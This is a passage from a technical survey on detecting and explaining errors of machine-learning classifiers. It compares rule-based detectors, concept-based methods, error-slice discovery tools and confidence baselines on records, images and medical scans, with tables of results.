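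Correction is easier with two classes, because a wrong "no" must be a "yes". If 60 of 100 flagged outputs are wrong, reversing all 100 makes 60 right instead of 40. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the theorem as a reason not to judge such systems by detection alone, since a system that detects errors accurately can still perform worse overall if it reassigns labels badly.

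### Experiments on journeys, images and prices

Xi and colleagues tested the rules on GPS tracks from the GeoLife project, which a neural network classified as walking, cycling, bus, car or train. They kept the training and test journeys separate, because earlier studies had included parts of the same journey in both. One set of the rules' conditions came from yes/no classifiers for the individual classes, and another checked whether the speed exceeded a maximum taken from the training data.

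For one of three network designs, the rules caught 98.2% of the errors, and 98.7% of their flags were correct. For LRCN, the best published design at the time, they caught 78% of the errors and almost every flag was correct, giving an F1 score of 0.875 for error detection.

The rules were much less effective at correcting errors than at detecting them. The first network's accuracy stayed at 0.755 with the rules, even though they could identify nearly all of its errors. LRCN's accuracy rose from 0.747 to 0.760. One would expect these results if none of the other four labels was clearly better for the flagged journeys.

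In a second test, the researchers left walking and driving out of the training data. Rules learned from the same incomplete data improved accuracy by 6.4% to 8.5%, although they could not assign the two missing classes. The researchers then added 20% of the samples from those classes to the data for learning rules, without retraining the networks. Accuracy reached 0.65 for all three networks, an improvement of 17% to 18%.

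Kricheli and colleagues found detection harder on images. Their classifiers gave each image a coarse label, such as "tank", and a fine one, such as "T-14". The conditions included labels from the other level, the outputs of a second classifier, and yes/no classifiers for individual classes. The table gives the error F1 of their method, of DetRuleLearn with the same conditions, and of a neural network trained to recognize errors:

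| Dataset | Neural error detector | DetRuleLearn | Kricheli and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.832 |
| 50 ImageNet classes | 0.690 | 0.728 | 0.778 |
| 36 OpenImages classes | 0.637 | 0.465 | 0.658 |

The new objective helped most on OpenImages, where DetRuleLearn did worse than the neural detector, and made little difference on military vehicles. The comparison with the neural detector doesn't isolate the benefit of rules, because the rules could also use the outputs of additional classifiers.

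Those additional classifiers probably accounted for most of the errors detected. On the military test set, the coarse and fine labels contradicted each other for 126 of 1,621 images, but about 740 fine labels were wrong, so contradictions alone could have revealed at most 17% of the wrong fine labels.

Kricheli and colleagues also used the contradictions to improve the classifiers. They had not told the system which fine labels belonged to which coarse ones, but the learned rules recovered most of these relationships. They then retrained the classifiers with a penalty for breaking the recovered rules. Fine-label accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.4% on military vehicles, from 57.7% to 60.1% on OpenImages and from 85.8% to 86.3% on ImageNet.

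Lee, Ngu and colleagues (2024), in *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach*, applied the rules to a two-class task. They trained many networks to predict whether the next day's price of cobalt, copper, magnesium or nickel would lie more than two standard deviations from its recent average. One network made the main prediction, and the other networks' predictions served as conditions in the rules. A learned rule could change the main prediction from "no spike" to "spike" when a specific one of the other networks predicted a spike.

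For cobalt, the rules raised the best network's recall from 0.65 to 0.85 and lowered its precision from 0.82 to 0.80. F1 rose by 0.10 for cobalt, by 0.06 to 0.07 for magnesium and nickel, and by only 0.01 for copper. These results fit the argument that correction is easier with two classes, but the test set was small. For cobalt, it covered about 416 days, of which roughly 15% were spikes, so the higher recall means the rules caught about a dozen more spikes. Lee and colleagues also compared the rules only with single networks, so any reasonable way of combining the networks may achieve some of the same gain.

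None of these three papers compares its rules with the classifier's own confidence, so their results don't show whether the rules find errors that low confidence would miss.

### Rules in unfamiliar weather

In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) tested how well rules work under distribution shift. They trained six object detectors on simulated aerial photographs, one for clear weather and one each for rain, snow, fog, dust and falling maple leaves. The test images mixed several kinds of weather. The rules' conditions included the colour inside an object's bounding box and whether a pedestrian overlapped a vehicle.

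The rules helped the detector trained in clear conditions the most. On the second of three test sets, its precision rose from 0.16 to 0.54, while its recall fell only from 0.14 to 0.13. If these figures are totals over all classes, the rules must have deleted about 70% of its detections, nearly all of them wrong. The snow and dust detectors gained two or three points of precision and lost one to five points of recall. The rules changed nothing for the other three detectors on any test set, possibly because those detectors' training errors didn't match any of the proposed conditions closely enough.

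Rules for a single model can only remove labels, which can reduce recall. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) uses several detectors to recover the lost recall. After each detector's rules remove suspected errors, an optimization program decides which detectors to trust for which classes. It keeps as many labels as possible while limiting how often two detectors give the same object conflicting labels.

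On 15 test sets, this improved F1 by an average of 13.6% over the best single detector. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.57 on one set, but only from 0.18 to 0.21 in some of the worst weather. Majority voting was a weak baseline, with a lower F1 than the average single detector on all 15 sets. The best single detector is a harder baseline to beat, because nobody would know in advance which detector it was.

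### Limits learned from normal cases

EDCR learns from a classifier's mistakes, while the statistical quantile rules in *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* require only correctly labeled examples. A user chooses some measurable properties and a form for the rules. For each class, a program then finds the range that contains 98% of the training examples. If validation data is available, the program discards any rule whose range on that data differs too much from its range on the training data.

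A simple rule learned from street scenes is that a car's aspect ratio lies between 0.07 and 2.77. Other rules combine two properties. The boxes around objects are sorted into four groups by one property, and each group has its own learned range for the other. The rule whose violations were errors 92% of the time relates the size of a "person" box to its vertical position. For the smallest boxes, the position must be between 303 and 514 pixels, and for the largest, between 407 and 764. People close to the camera look large and usually stand low in the picture, so a large box high up is suspicious.

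The 92% is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the detector's usual error rate for people or the number of boxes that broke the rule. Both are needed to calculate the gain in precision.

Breaking a randomly chosen rule is much weaker evidence. By design, about 2% of normal cases break each rule, and the object-detection task had 36 rules per class. If the rules were independent, a correct box would break at least one of them 52% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because many rules overlap. Still, correct boxes can break rules too, so the paper's method needs its linear model to learn which violations indicate errors.

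Fixing violations also doesn't necessarily fix errors. The same paper describes a method that adjusts a model during use so that its outputs break fewer rules. On an image classification task, the method removed 22% of the violations, but accuracy rose only from 80.47% to 80.51%. It helped more with filling in missing hospital measurements, where it removed 69% of the violations and reduced the squared error by about a third.

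### A flag or a graded score

A system can act on a yes/no flag without anyone choosing a threshold for each output. The flag can also be used in further logical reasoning, which made it possible to retrain classifiers on the recovered label relationships and to combine the six weather detectors. A reviewer can read the rule's condition to see why a prediction was flagged.

A flag doesn't rank outputs within the flagged group or within the rest. In the "Toyota" example, 60 of the 100 flagged outputs are wrong, but someone with time to check only 30 of them doesn't know where to start. Someone with time to check 300 outputs gets no help after the first 100. The flag covers 30% of the errors and 5% of the correct outputs, so if ties count as half, its error AUROC is (1 + 0.30 − 0.05)/2, or 0.625. A flag can still rank errors well if it is nearly always right. By the same calculation, the rules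 for the network on which Xi and colleagues' error detection worked best would have an error AUROC of about 0.99.

Outputs without a flag can also be a problem. In the example, 140 of the remaining 900 (15.6%) are wrong. If a check takes 2 minutes and a missed error wastes 20, as in the catalogue example, leaving one of these outputs unchecked loses 3.1 minutes on average. Under Chow's rule, all 1,000 outputs would therefore go to review. A graded score might identify several hundred of the 900 as safe to accept, but the flag doesn't distinguish among them.

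However, the theorems assume that nobody checks the withdrawn labels when they derive the loss of recall. A reviewer who checks all 100 flagged outputs would restore the 40 correct ones, so the loss would instead be the 80 minutes spent checking those 40. For an auditor, the formulas matter less than the share of flags that are right and the share of errors that are flagged.

Rules can produce a score instead of a yes/no answer. DetRuleLearn joins its conditions with "or", so an output that meets three of them gets the same flag as an output that meets one. Each condition's error rate could instead contribute to a score, much as LearnRisk weights its rules. Lee and colleagues list the lack of probabilities as a shortcoming of their method, and Chuprov and colleagues call for well-calibrated error signals. Confidence can also help choose between conflicting labels. A faster version of the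 method for combining weather detectors resolved such conflicts in favor of the most confident detector, and F1 fell by 10% to 17% without this step.

The newest version of the method computes a graded score but converts it into a flag. Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, wanted rules that would work in places for which nobody had written suitable conditions. One older condition, for example, checked whether a pedestrian was on the street, which requires a map of the street in each image. The new rules instead use the distances between a detector's internal representation of an object and three typical representations of each class. A second model turns these distances into a probability of error, and the rule flags any output for which that probability exceeds a threshold.

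These rules came within 0.002 of the handwritten rules' F1 in a test that excluded detections matching no real object. But they show a reviewer only that an error probability was above a threshold, whereas a handwritten rule gives a reason the reviewer can check, such as whether the pedestrian was on the street. The system computes the error probability for every detection, so it could also show reviewers which detections to check first.

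## The view that errors should be explained by concepts or groups of cases

The rule about differing years works because each catalogue record has a field for the year. A photograph has no such fields, and writing conditions by hand for every kind of scene is slow, so image researchers have looked for other sources of readable reasons. Some explain a single doubtful output by the concepts a model recognises in the picture, such as "four wheels". Others search for error slices, which are groups of cases with unusually many errors.

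### Checking an output against a list of attributes

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) introduced ORCA, a method for classifiers built on CLIP. CLIP measures how well an image matches a piece of text, so it can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. ORCA instead uses a language model to list *K* visual attributes for each class, scores the image against all of them with CLIP, and keeps the *K* highest-scoring attributes across all classes. If CLIP recognises the object clearly, these attributes should all belong to one class, so a mixture of classes suggests an error.

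In one of the paper's examples, CLIP takes a ship for an automobile because there is a road in the picture. Suppose that *K* is 5 and these attributes score highest (the order and the last attribute are invented):

| Rank | Attribute | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | four wheels | automobile | 0.272 |
| 2 | cargo area | truck | 0.245 |
| 3 | road vehicle | automobile | 0.211 |
| 4 | trailer | truck | 0.167 |
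| 5 | windscreen | automobile | 0.105 |

The simpler version of ORCA counts attributes. Automobile has three of the five, so the output is "automobile" with a confidence of 0.60. The other version gives more weight to higher ranks:

weight of rank *i* = ln(*K* + 2 − *i*) / (sum of the same expression over all *K* ranks)

With these weights, the confidence is 0.272 + 0.211 + 0.105 = 0.59. If the three automobile attributes had ranked in the top three, the count would still give 0.60, but the weighted confidence would be 0.73. The two versions can also output different classes. If the truck attributes had ranked first and second, the weighted version would have output "truck" with a confidence of 0.52.

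A reviewer who sees "four wheels" and "cargo area" next to a picture of a ship can guess that the road in the picture caused the error. ORCA needs no training and no examples of errors, but it does need an image-text model and good lists of attributes for each class. For two datasets with ten classes each, Nguyen and colleagues picked the ten most distinctive attributes per class by hand. For larger datasets, they took candidates from an existing collection and kept those that best matched images of the class, which requires labeled images.

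The table shows error AUROC for one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. The middle column comes from a simpler method that averages each class's attribute scores and then computes confidence with softmax as usual.

| Dataset | Confidence from class names | Confidence from averaged attributes | ORCA, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8892 | 0.8928 | 0.8900 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8115 | 0.8254 | 0.8340 |
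| ImageNet | 0.7944 | 0.8077 | 0.8091 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.7642 | 0.7393 | 0.7755 |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 0.7792 | 0.7747 | 0.7824 |

On ImageNet, ORCA is 1.5 points ahead of confidence from class names, but only 0.14 points ahead of plain confidence on the same attributes. Most of the gain therefore comes from using attributes, which also raised accuracy from 58.4% to 63.2%. By the AUGRC formula, the ImageNet result is 0.137 for confidence from class names and 0.112 for both attribute-based methods. ORCA's ranking helped more on EuroSAT. It did not lead on CIFAR-10, and on RESISC45 an average over several wordings of the class names reached 0.7840.

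The counting version was better than confidence from class names at catching confident errors on CIFAR-10. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the right outputs, it accepted 51% of the wrong ones, compared with 59% for confidence from class names.

ORCA typically fails when an error comes from a concept that none of its lists includes, such as an unusual camera angle. The top attributes may then all belong to the same wrong class, which makes the confidence 1. Conversely, a correct output can look doubtful when classes share attributes, as trucks and automobiles share "four wheels".

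The image-text model may also misjudge an attribute. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) asked three such models to compare images with increasing amounts of red and found that their judgements could contradict one another and the true order. One model's image-processing part contained the right order, so the model probably went wrong when turning that information into an answer.

### Concepts from inside the network

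A detector can look for concepts in the classifier's internal representation instead of asking about a fixed list. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites each internal representation as a combination of a few directions, chosen here from 49,152, and then reconstructs the original from them. Each direction may correspond to a concept, such as an acoustic guitar. FailSAE keeps the 300 most active directions for a picture and passes them to a small neural network that predicts whether CLIP's output is wrong. A final round of training adjusts the directions so that they predict errors better.

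A harder test combined ordinary errors, errors on blurred or noisy images, and errors caused by deliberate attacks. On ImageNet, FailSAE had an error AUROC of 0.814, the best of the other trained detectors had 0.776, and ORCA had 0.605. FailSAE was trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of failure and ORCA had no training, so FailSAE's lead over ORCA doesn't show that internal concepts are better than written ones. The comparison also left out the classifier's plain confidence.

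Many of the directions are hard to interpret. Ma, Liu and Zhu looked at the ten images that activated each direction most and checked whether they shared a concept tied to a class. Among the 5% of directions with the strongest average activation, 25.5% passed, as did 44.1% of the top 1%. Some of the others may represent a recognizable style or texture, but a reviewer could not count on finding a clear concept behind a high risk. The small network's output also doesn't show how it combines the directions.

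Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, applied the same idea to models that outline tumours in medical scans. These models label each pixel rather than the whole image, and an outline counts as a failure if it overlaps too little with an expert's. They extracted concepts from six layers of the model and trained boosted decision trees to predict failures from them. When an outline failed, fewer concepts were active, and those that were active were weaker. One concept that tracked prostate tumours was strongly active in a successful case but barely active in a failed one.

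The detector transferred fairly well to new data. On a prostate dataset it had not been trained on, it detected errors with an AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for four scores based on the model's output. Two radiologists agreed with every label in a sample of the concepts, but the sample included only concepts that had already matched an annotated structure. Some of the most predictive concepts had no readable meaning. The researchers also say that their method finds concepts that accompany failures but may not cause them.

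### Defining a group of errors

An engineer who wants to repair a classifier needs to know which errors recur. For that purpose, a slice is a function *g* that gives 1 for every case in a group and 0 for all others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, state the usual definition of an error slice:

(mean loss over cases with *g* = 1) − (mean loss over all cases) > τ

If the loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, the two means are error rates. Suppose a classifier makes 830 errors on the 41,416 catalogue pairs, an error rate of 2%. In 600 of the pairs, one record lacks a year, and the classifier gets 150 of these pairs wrong. Its error rate on this group is 25%, so "one year missing" is an error slice for any τ below 0.23.

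This slice contains 18% of the errors and 1% of the correct outputs. Used alone as a risk score, it would have an error AUROC of only about 0.58. It is more useful for repair, because it identifies one weakness behind 150 errors. An EDCR condition that raises precision is also an error slice, restricted to outputs of one class.

Other definitions change the comparison. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, compare cases of the same true class with and without an attribute. This prevents a difficult class from making every attribute common in it look like a cause of errors. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, compare a slice with all the cases outside it and require the difference to be both statistically significant and large. They measure its size by

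effect size = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

An effect size of 1 means that the average losses differ by about one standard deviation.

### Decision trees fitted to the errors

For data in a table, the simplest way to find error slices is to mark each output as right or wrong and fit a decision tree to the marks. Each path through the tree describes a group, such as "one year is missing and the titles are short". This tree separates errors from correct outputs, whereas LearnRisk's trees separate matches from non-matches. The method needs cases with known answers, a table of readable attributes and enough errors to learn from.

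Common software already includes such trees. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes a tool that draws one to show which groups have high error rates. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI text dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio (preview)*, each node displays its error rate and its share of all errors. Both numbers matter because a node with an error rate of 100% may hold only two cases. ER-Evaluation's *Error Analysis* fits a tree to the errors of a record-matching system and limits it to three levels in its example.

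A decision tree puts every case into one leaf, so it can find at most one of two overlapping slices. Its first split also affects all later ones. Chung and colleagues compared a tree with a search through all combinations of attribute values, a method that can find overlapping slices. The classifier predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Both methods first reported married people, a group of 14,065 with an effect size of 0.58. The search then found husbands, wives and people with certain capital gains, each described by a single condition. The tree's next slice took four conditions to describe and contained seven people.

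### Finding slices in images

Images have no ready-made attributes to split on, so one approach is to group similar cases first and name the groups afterwards. *Domino* (2022) does this with a mixture model, which assigns each case a probability of belonging to each of several clusters. A case fits a cluster well if its CLIP representation, true class and predicted class are all typical of that cluster. Giving more weight to the true and predicted classes produces clusters with more uniform errors but less similar images. Domino then names each cluster by finding phrases whose CLIP representations lie close to it.

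A cluster's name can be wrong even when the cluster contains many errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) points out that a cluster may hold only some of the cases that fit its name. Suppose a cluster named "dogs on snow" has a 40% error rate but contains only the blurred pictures of dogs on snow. The error rate for all dogs on snow may be normal, in which case collecting more pictures of dogs on snow would not fix the problem. Even so, participants in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) formed more correct hypotheses from Domino's clusters than from a baseline's.

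The alternative is to name attributes first and then search their combinations. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a multimodal GPT model to suggest attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as visibility, clutter and sharpness. The model then assigns every image a value for each attribute, so a program can treat the images as rows in a table. A slice is a combination of these values, such as "white, not holding an item, teddy bear". ResNet18 tended to confuse the images in that slice with polar bears.

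The number of possible slices grows quickly with the number of attributes. With *n* attributes of *m* values each, there are (1 + *m*)^*n* − 1 slices, or about 95 trillion for 20 attributes with four values each. Limiting slices to at most three attributes leaves 76,080.

HiBug2 reduces the work by discarding any slice with fewer than ten images. Adding a condition never increases the number of images, so the program can also skip every more specific version of a discarded slice. It cannot skip the more specific versions of a slice with a low error rate, because one of them may have a high error rate. For combinations of four attributes, the search was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination.

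HiBug2 counts a slice as an error slice if its accuracy is more than 0.2 below the classifier's overall accuracy. In a test with five kinds of bear from ImageNet, it found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for another image-text model, BLIP. These lists are too long to expect anyone to read, but a program can use them to choose new training data. Adding 500 images from the worst slices raised ResNet18's accuracy from 0.780 to 0.839, compared with 0.817 for 500 random images. The slices therefore helped in choosing images, although adding random images gave more than half of the same gain.

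Combinations of attributes also leave out relations between objects. For example, "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't express that a person is in front of the bicycle. In GH-ESD, a language model instead writes each hypothesis as a full phrase, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model estimates how well each object fits the hypothesis, and the method keeps the hypothesis if errors are more frequent among objects that fit it better.

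Zhang and colleagues tested this on failures of object detectors that experts had sorted into 21 known slices. GH-ESD proposed 102 slices, and HiBug2 proposed 3,666. A language model judged 74% of GH-ESD's slices and 36% of HiBug2's to be relevant to a known slice, so these percentages are approximate. GH-ESD also recovered 90% of the known slices, compared with 71% for HiBug2.

### Slices based on a classifier's own concepts

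Domino and HiBug2 get their descriptions from a separate model, so the descriptions may mention image features that the classifier didn't use. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working with concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first estimate the probability of each concept on a list, such as "medium size" or "lake background" for a bird. They then predict the class from those probabilities alone.

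CB-SLICE starts with the wrong outputs on validation data and looks for concepts that could have changed them. For each concept it computes

(1 − *c*) × *D*(absent) + *c* × *D*(present)

where *c* is the concept's predicted probability and *D* measures how much the class probabilities change if someone sets the concept to absent or present. The method keeps the highest-scoring concepts for each class. It then clusters the wrong outputs by their predictions for these concepts, with extra training terms that favour clusters whose members share the same true and predicted concepts. Finally, it describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which cases belong to it.

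The score can miss confident mistakes. If *c* is 0.99 and setting the concept to absent would change the class probabilities by 2, that change adds only 0.02 to the score, even if the concept is wrong and caused the error. Filtering by the score still gave better slices than using all the concepts.

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on datasets with known error slices, such as land birds photographed over water. Their main measure, precision@10, matches each known slice with the discovered slice that fits it best and takes the share of that slice's ten most typical members that belong to the known one. These results are for classifiers that learned concepts first and classes afterwards:

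| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

GEORGE, an older method that clusters a classifier's internal representations within each class, did about as well as CB-SLICE on MetaShift but worse on the other three datasets. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that part of CB-SLICE's advantage may come from clustering only the wrong outputs. The results also depend on the setup. Zhang and colleagues report a precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.72, possibly because they drew their validation images from the training data, where land birds over water are rare, instead of using the more balanced official set.

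The descriptions can show which stage of the classifier failed. In MNIST-Sum, the classifier adds two handwritten digits between 0 and 3. One slice contained pairs of threes whose sum came out as 5 because the classifier read the right-hand 3 as a 2. In another slice, the classifier recognised both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. These digits weren't red, unlike most pairs of ones in the training data, so the second stage, which adds the digits, had little training on such pairs. An engineer would fix the first problem by adding more varied threes to the training data, and the second by adding more pairs of ones that aren't red.

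CB-SLICE requires a concept bottleneck model and training labels for all the relevant concepts. The bird dataset had labels for 112 body-part concepts and the background. If the labels don't include the concept behind an error, the method has to describe the slice by other concepts that happen to occur with the missing one.

### Adding reports and metadata

Medical images often come with text that can supply the missing descriptions. The framework of Liu and colleagues extends Domino to chest X-rays by combining representations of the image, the radiologist's report and metadata such as the camera view. It names a slice with words that are more typical of the slice's reports or metadata than of those for correctly classified images of the same class. It does not need access to the classifier's internals.

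Liu and colleagues planted three faults in classifiers by changing their training data. One classifier learned to associate medical devices, such as tubes, with the absence of a collapsed lung. Another saw very few side views of enlarged hearts. A third trained on frontal views in which 30% of the positive labels were wrong. For each fault, the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times with 1,000 training images and 300 test images. The table shows precision@10, except that the last row gives the share of all misclassified images with the planted attribute:

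| Input to the clustering | Devices | Rare side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| No clustering | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Metadata worked best for the rare side view because it records the view directly. For wrong labels, metadata was the worst input, and more than half of its runs produced no valid slice. Only three of the seven inputs did better than no clustering on that fault. The words naming the slices were often informative, such as "tube" and "line" for the devices and "lateral" for the side view. For the wrong labels, the framework found "portable", which makes sense only to a reader who knows that portable X-rays are usually frontal.

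### Slices found by chance

A search that examines thousands of slices will find some with many errors even if the classifier has no particular weakness. If each test has a false-alarm rate of α and the *m* tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^*m*

With α at 5%, this is 34% for 8 tests, as Chung and colleagues note, and over 99% for 100.

HiBug2's criterion sets a minimum size and a minimum difference but includes no significance test. If a classifier has an accuracy of 0.78 on every kind of image, a slice of ten images counts as an error slice when at most five outputs are right, which happens by chance 4.8% of the time. Among 10,000 slices of that size, about 480 would count as error slices. With 50 images per slice, the expected number drops to about four.

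Chung and colleagues use alpha-investing to control the share of false discoveries. The method starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and adds some back after each discovery. They test large slices with few conditions first, since these are the most likely to be true discoveries. The method doesn't need to know the number of tests in advance, so a user can keep exploring.

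*Context-Aware Testing* (2024) points out that stricter testing also misses more real slices. It therefore tests fewer slices, choosing those where there is a reason to expect errors. GH-ESD uses a similar strategy, and its results hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues added a correction for multiple tests.

Choosing slices by statistical significance favours large groups. *FreaAI* (2021) gives an example from census data in which a slice of 8,538 people with an accuracy of 0.797 was more significant than a slice of 122 people with an accuracy of 0.688. The large slice contains about 1,700 errors and the small one about 38, so an engineer would probably start with the large one. But a reviewer who can check only 100 outputs would find more errors in the small one.

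## Which scores rank errors best

Most classifiers already output probabilities, so a new risk score is worth adding only if it ranks errors better than confidence does. Chen and colleagues report that LearnRisk ranks errors much better than confidence on record matching. Jaeger and colleagues compared 13 scores on images and found that none of the newer ones beat confidence overall. Both findings can be right, because the studies differ in their data, classifiers and the labels each score could use.

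### LearnRisk on records

Chen and colleagues tested LearnRisk, their risk model built from one-sided rules, on four datasets. A filter had already removed the pairs that were very unlikely to match.

| Dataset | Record pairs | True matches |
|---|---|---|
| DBLP and Google Scholar (papers) | 41,416 | 5,073 |
| Abt and Buy (products) | 52,191 | 904 |
| Amazon and Google (mainly software) | 13,049 | 1,150 |
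| Songs | 144,946 | 6,842 |

The classifier was DeepMatcher, a neural network for matching records. The researchers trained it on 10%, 20% or 30% of the pairs in each dataset. They always used another 20% for validation and for training LearnRisk, and tested on the rest.

The main baselines for LearnRisk were confidence, TrustScore, its predecessor StaticRisk, and a vote among 20 networks trained on bootstrap samples. The vote's risk score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of networks that output "same paper". With 20 votes, this formula gives only 11 different values, which leaves many outputs tied. Averaging the networks' probabilities, as in a standard deep ensemble, would probably have been a stronger baseline.

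LearnRisk had the highest error AUROC in all twelve tests. In most of them, it beat confidence and the vote by more than 0.10, and TrustScore and StaticRisk by more than 0.05. On the three Songs splits, it scored 0.989, 0.984 and 0.992, while StaticRisk scored 0.798, 0.830 and 0.936.

Such differences matter to a reviewer. If 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, an error has, on average, 98 correct outputs ranked above it at an error AUROC of 0.99, and 1,078 at 0.89.

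In two further tests, the classifier's training data came from a different source than the validation and test data:

| Training data → test data | LearnRisk | StaticRisk | TrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP and ACM → DBLP and Google Scholar | 0.991 | 0.720 | 0.921 |
| Abt and Buy → Amazon and Google | 0.939 | 0.872 | 0.548 |

StaticRisk did poorly in the first test, and TrustScore was close to guessing in the second. LearnRisk did well in both, but it was also trained on labelled pairs from the new source.

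### MultiRisk on tissue images

Gul and colleagues tested MultiRisk, the extension of LearnRisk to many classes, on microscope images of breast tissue. Two tests used the 570 test images of the BRACS collection, which has seven classes, at their original resolution and at 512 × 512 pixels. For a third test, they trained the classifier on BRACS images regrouped into four classes and tested it on 80 images from another collection, BACH. The table shows error AUROC, and its last column gives the range over four versions of MultiRisk that each used one network's features instead of the usual selection and merging of features from several.

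| Test | Confidence | LearnRisk | MultiRisk | MultiRisk, one network's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRACS | 0.730 | 0.746 | 0.781 | 0.657–0.722 |
| BRACS, 512 × 512 | 0.729 | 0.738 | 0.756 | 0.692–0.747 |
| BRACS → BACH | 0.739 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.658–0.733 |

TrustScore and ConfidNet did worse than confidence in all three tests.

The BACH result is very uncertain. If about 20 of the 80 outputs were wrong, an error AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.07, nearly three times MultiRisk's lead over confidence. The difference between two scores on the same images is usually more certain than either score alone, but 80 images are too few to show which score ranks errors better. The paper also reports a second figure for this test, 0.753, in its comparison of design choices. The result on the original BRACS images is more certain, with a lead of 0.051 and a standard error of about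 0.02 for each score.

When MultiRisk used features from only one network, it ranked errors worse than confidence did in 10 of 12 cases. Most of its gain therefore seems to come from selecting and combining the features of several networks. The confidence score came from only one network, and the comparison did not include the average confidence of all the networks, so an ordinary ensemble might have achieved some of the same improvement without rules.

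### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts, a benchmark that applies error detectors and detectors of unusual inputs to the same classifiers and tests how well each identifies wrong outputs.

The researchers trained classifiers on six image datasets, which included wildlife photographs, tissue images and house numbers as well as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used convolutional networks and a Vision Transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches. The test images came from the same source as the training data or differed from it in one of three ways:

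- Some images were corrupted, for example by noise or blur, with 15 types of corruption at five intensities.
- Some showed new varieties of a known class.
- Some belonged to classes that the classifier had never seen, so any label it gave them was wrong.

The scores included confidence, entropy, several measures from Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet and a distance designed to detect unusual inputs. The main metric was AURC, for which lower is better. Here are some results for the convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000.

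| Test images | Confidence | Confidence averaged over 50 dropout runs | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |
| Tissue | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 |
| Tissue, new varieties | 143 | 151 | 132 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 |

Confidence, from one run or averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best on every test without new classes. ConfidNet did better on tissue images but much worse on wildlife. The scores designed for unusual inputs were best when the new classes were completely unrelated to the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. They lost this advantage on most of the less extreme shifts. Measuring epistemic uncertainty separately gave no clear advantage on shifted data.

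AURC rewards accuracy as well as ranking, so these results don't show that confidence always ranks errors best. On ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, ConfidNet had a higher error AUROC than the dropout average, but dropout had the better AURC because averaging made the classifier more accurate. The results are also sensitive to a few very confident errors, a property of AURC that Traub and colleagues later criticized.

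The benchmark also showed that rounding can make confidence look worse than it is. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a confidence very close to 1 may be rounded to exactly 1. With two classes and the usual 32-bit numbers, this happens when the logits differ by about 17. Outputs that were in a useful order then become tied. For the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of outputs, and the error AUROC of confidence was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers, compared with 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. A new score could therefore appear to beat confidence by nine points only because of rounding.

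Confidence is also hard to beat in classifiers that combine several kinds of input. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, compared five scores for networks that recognise actions in videos. Confidence was best on one of four datasets and within 0.4 points of the best score on the others. The researchers got a larger improvement, up to 1.6 points over the best earlier method, by changing how they trained the networks.

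### Adding a second signal to confidence

A score that ranks errors less well than confidence does could still be useful when combined with confidence, as long as the score identifies different errors. But a poor combination can rank errors less well than confidence alone.

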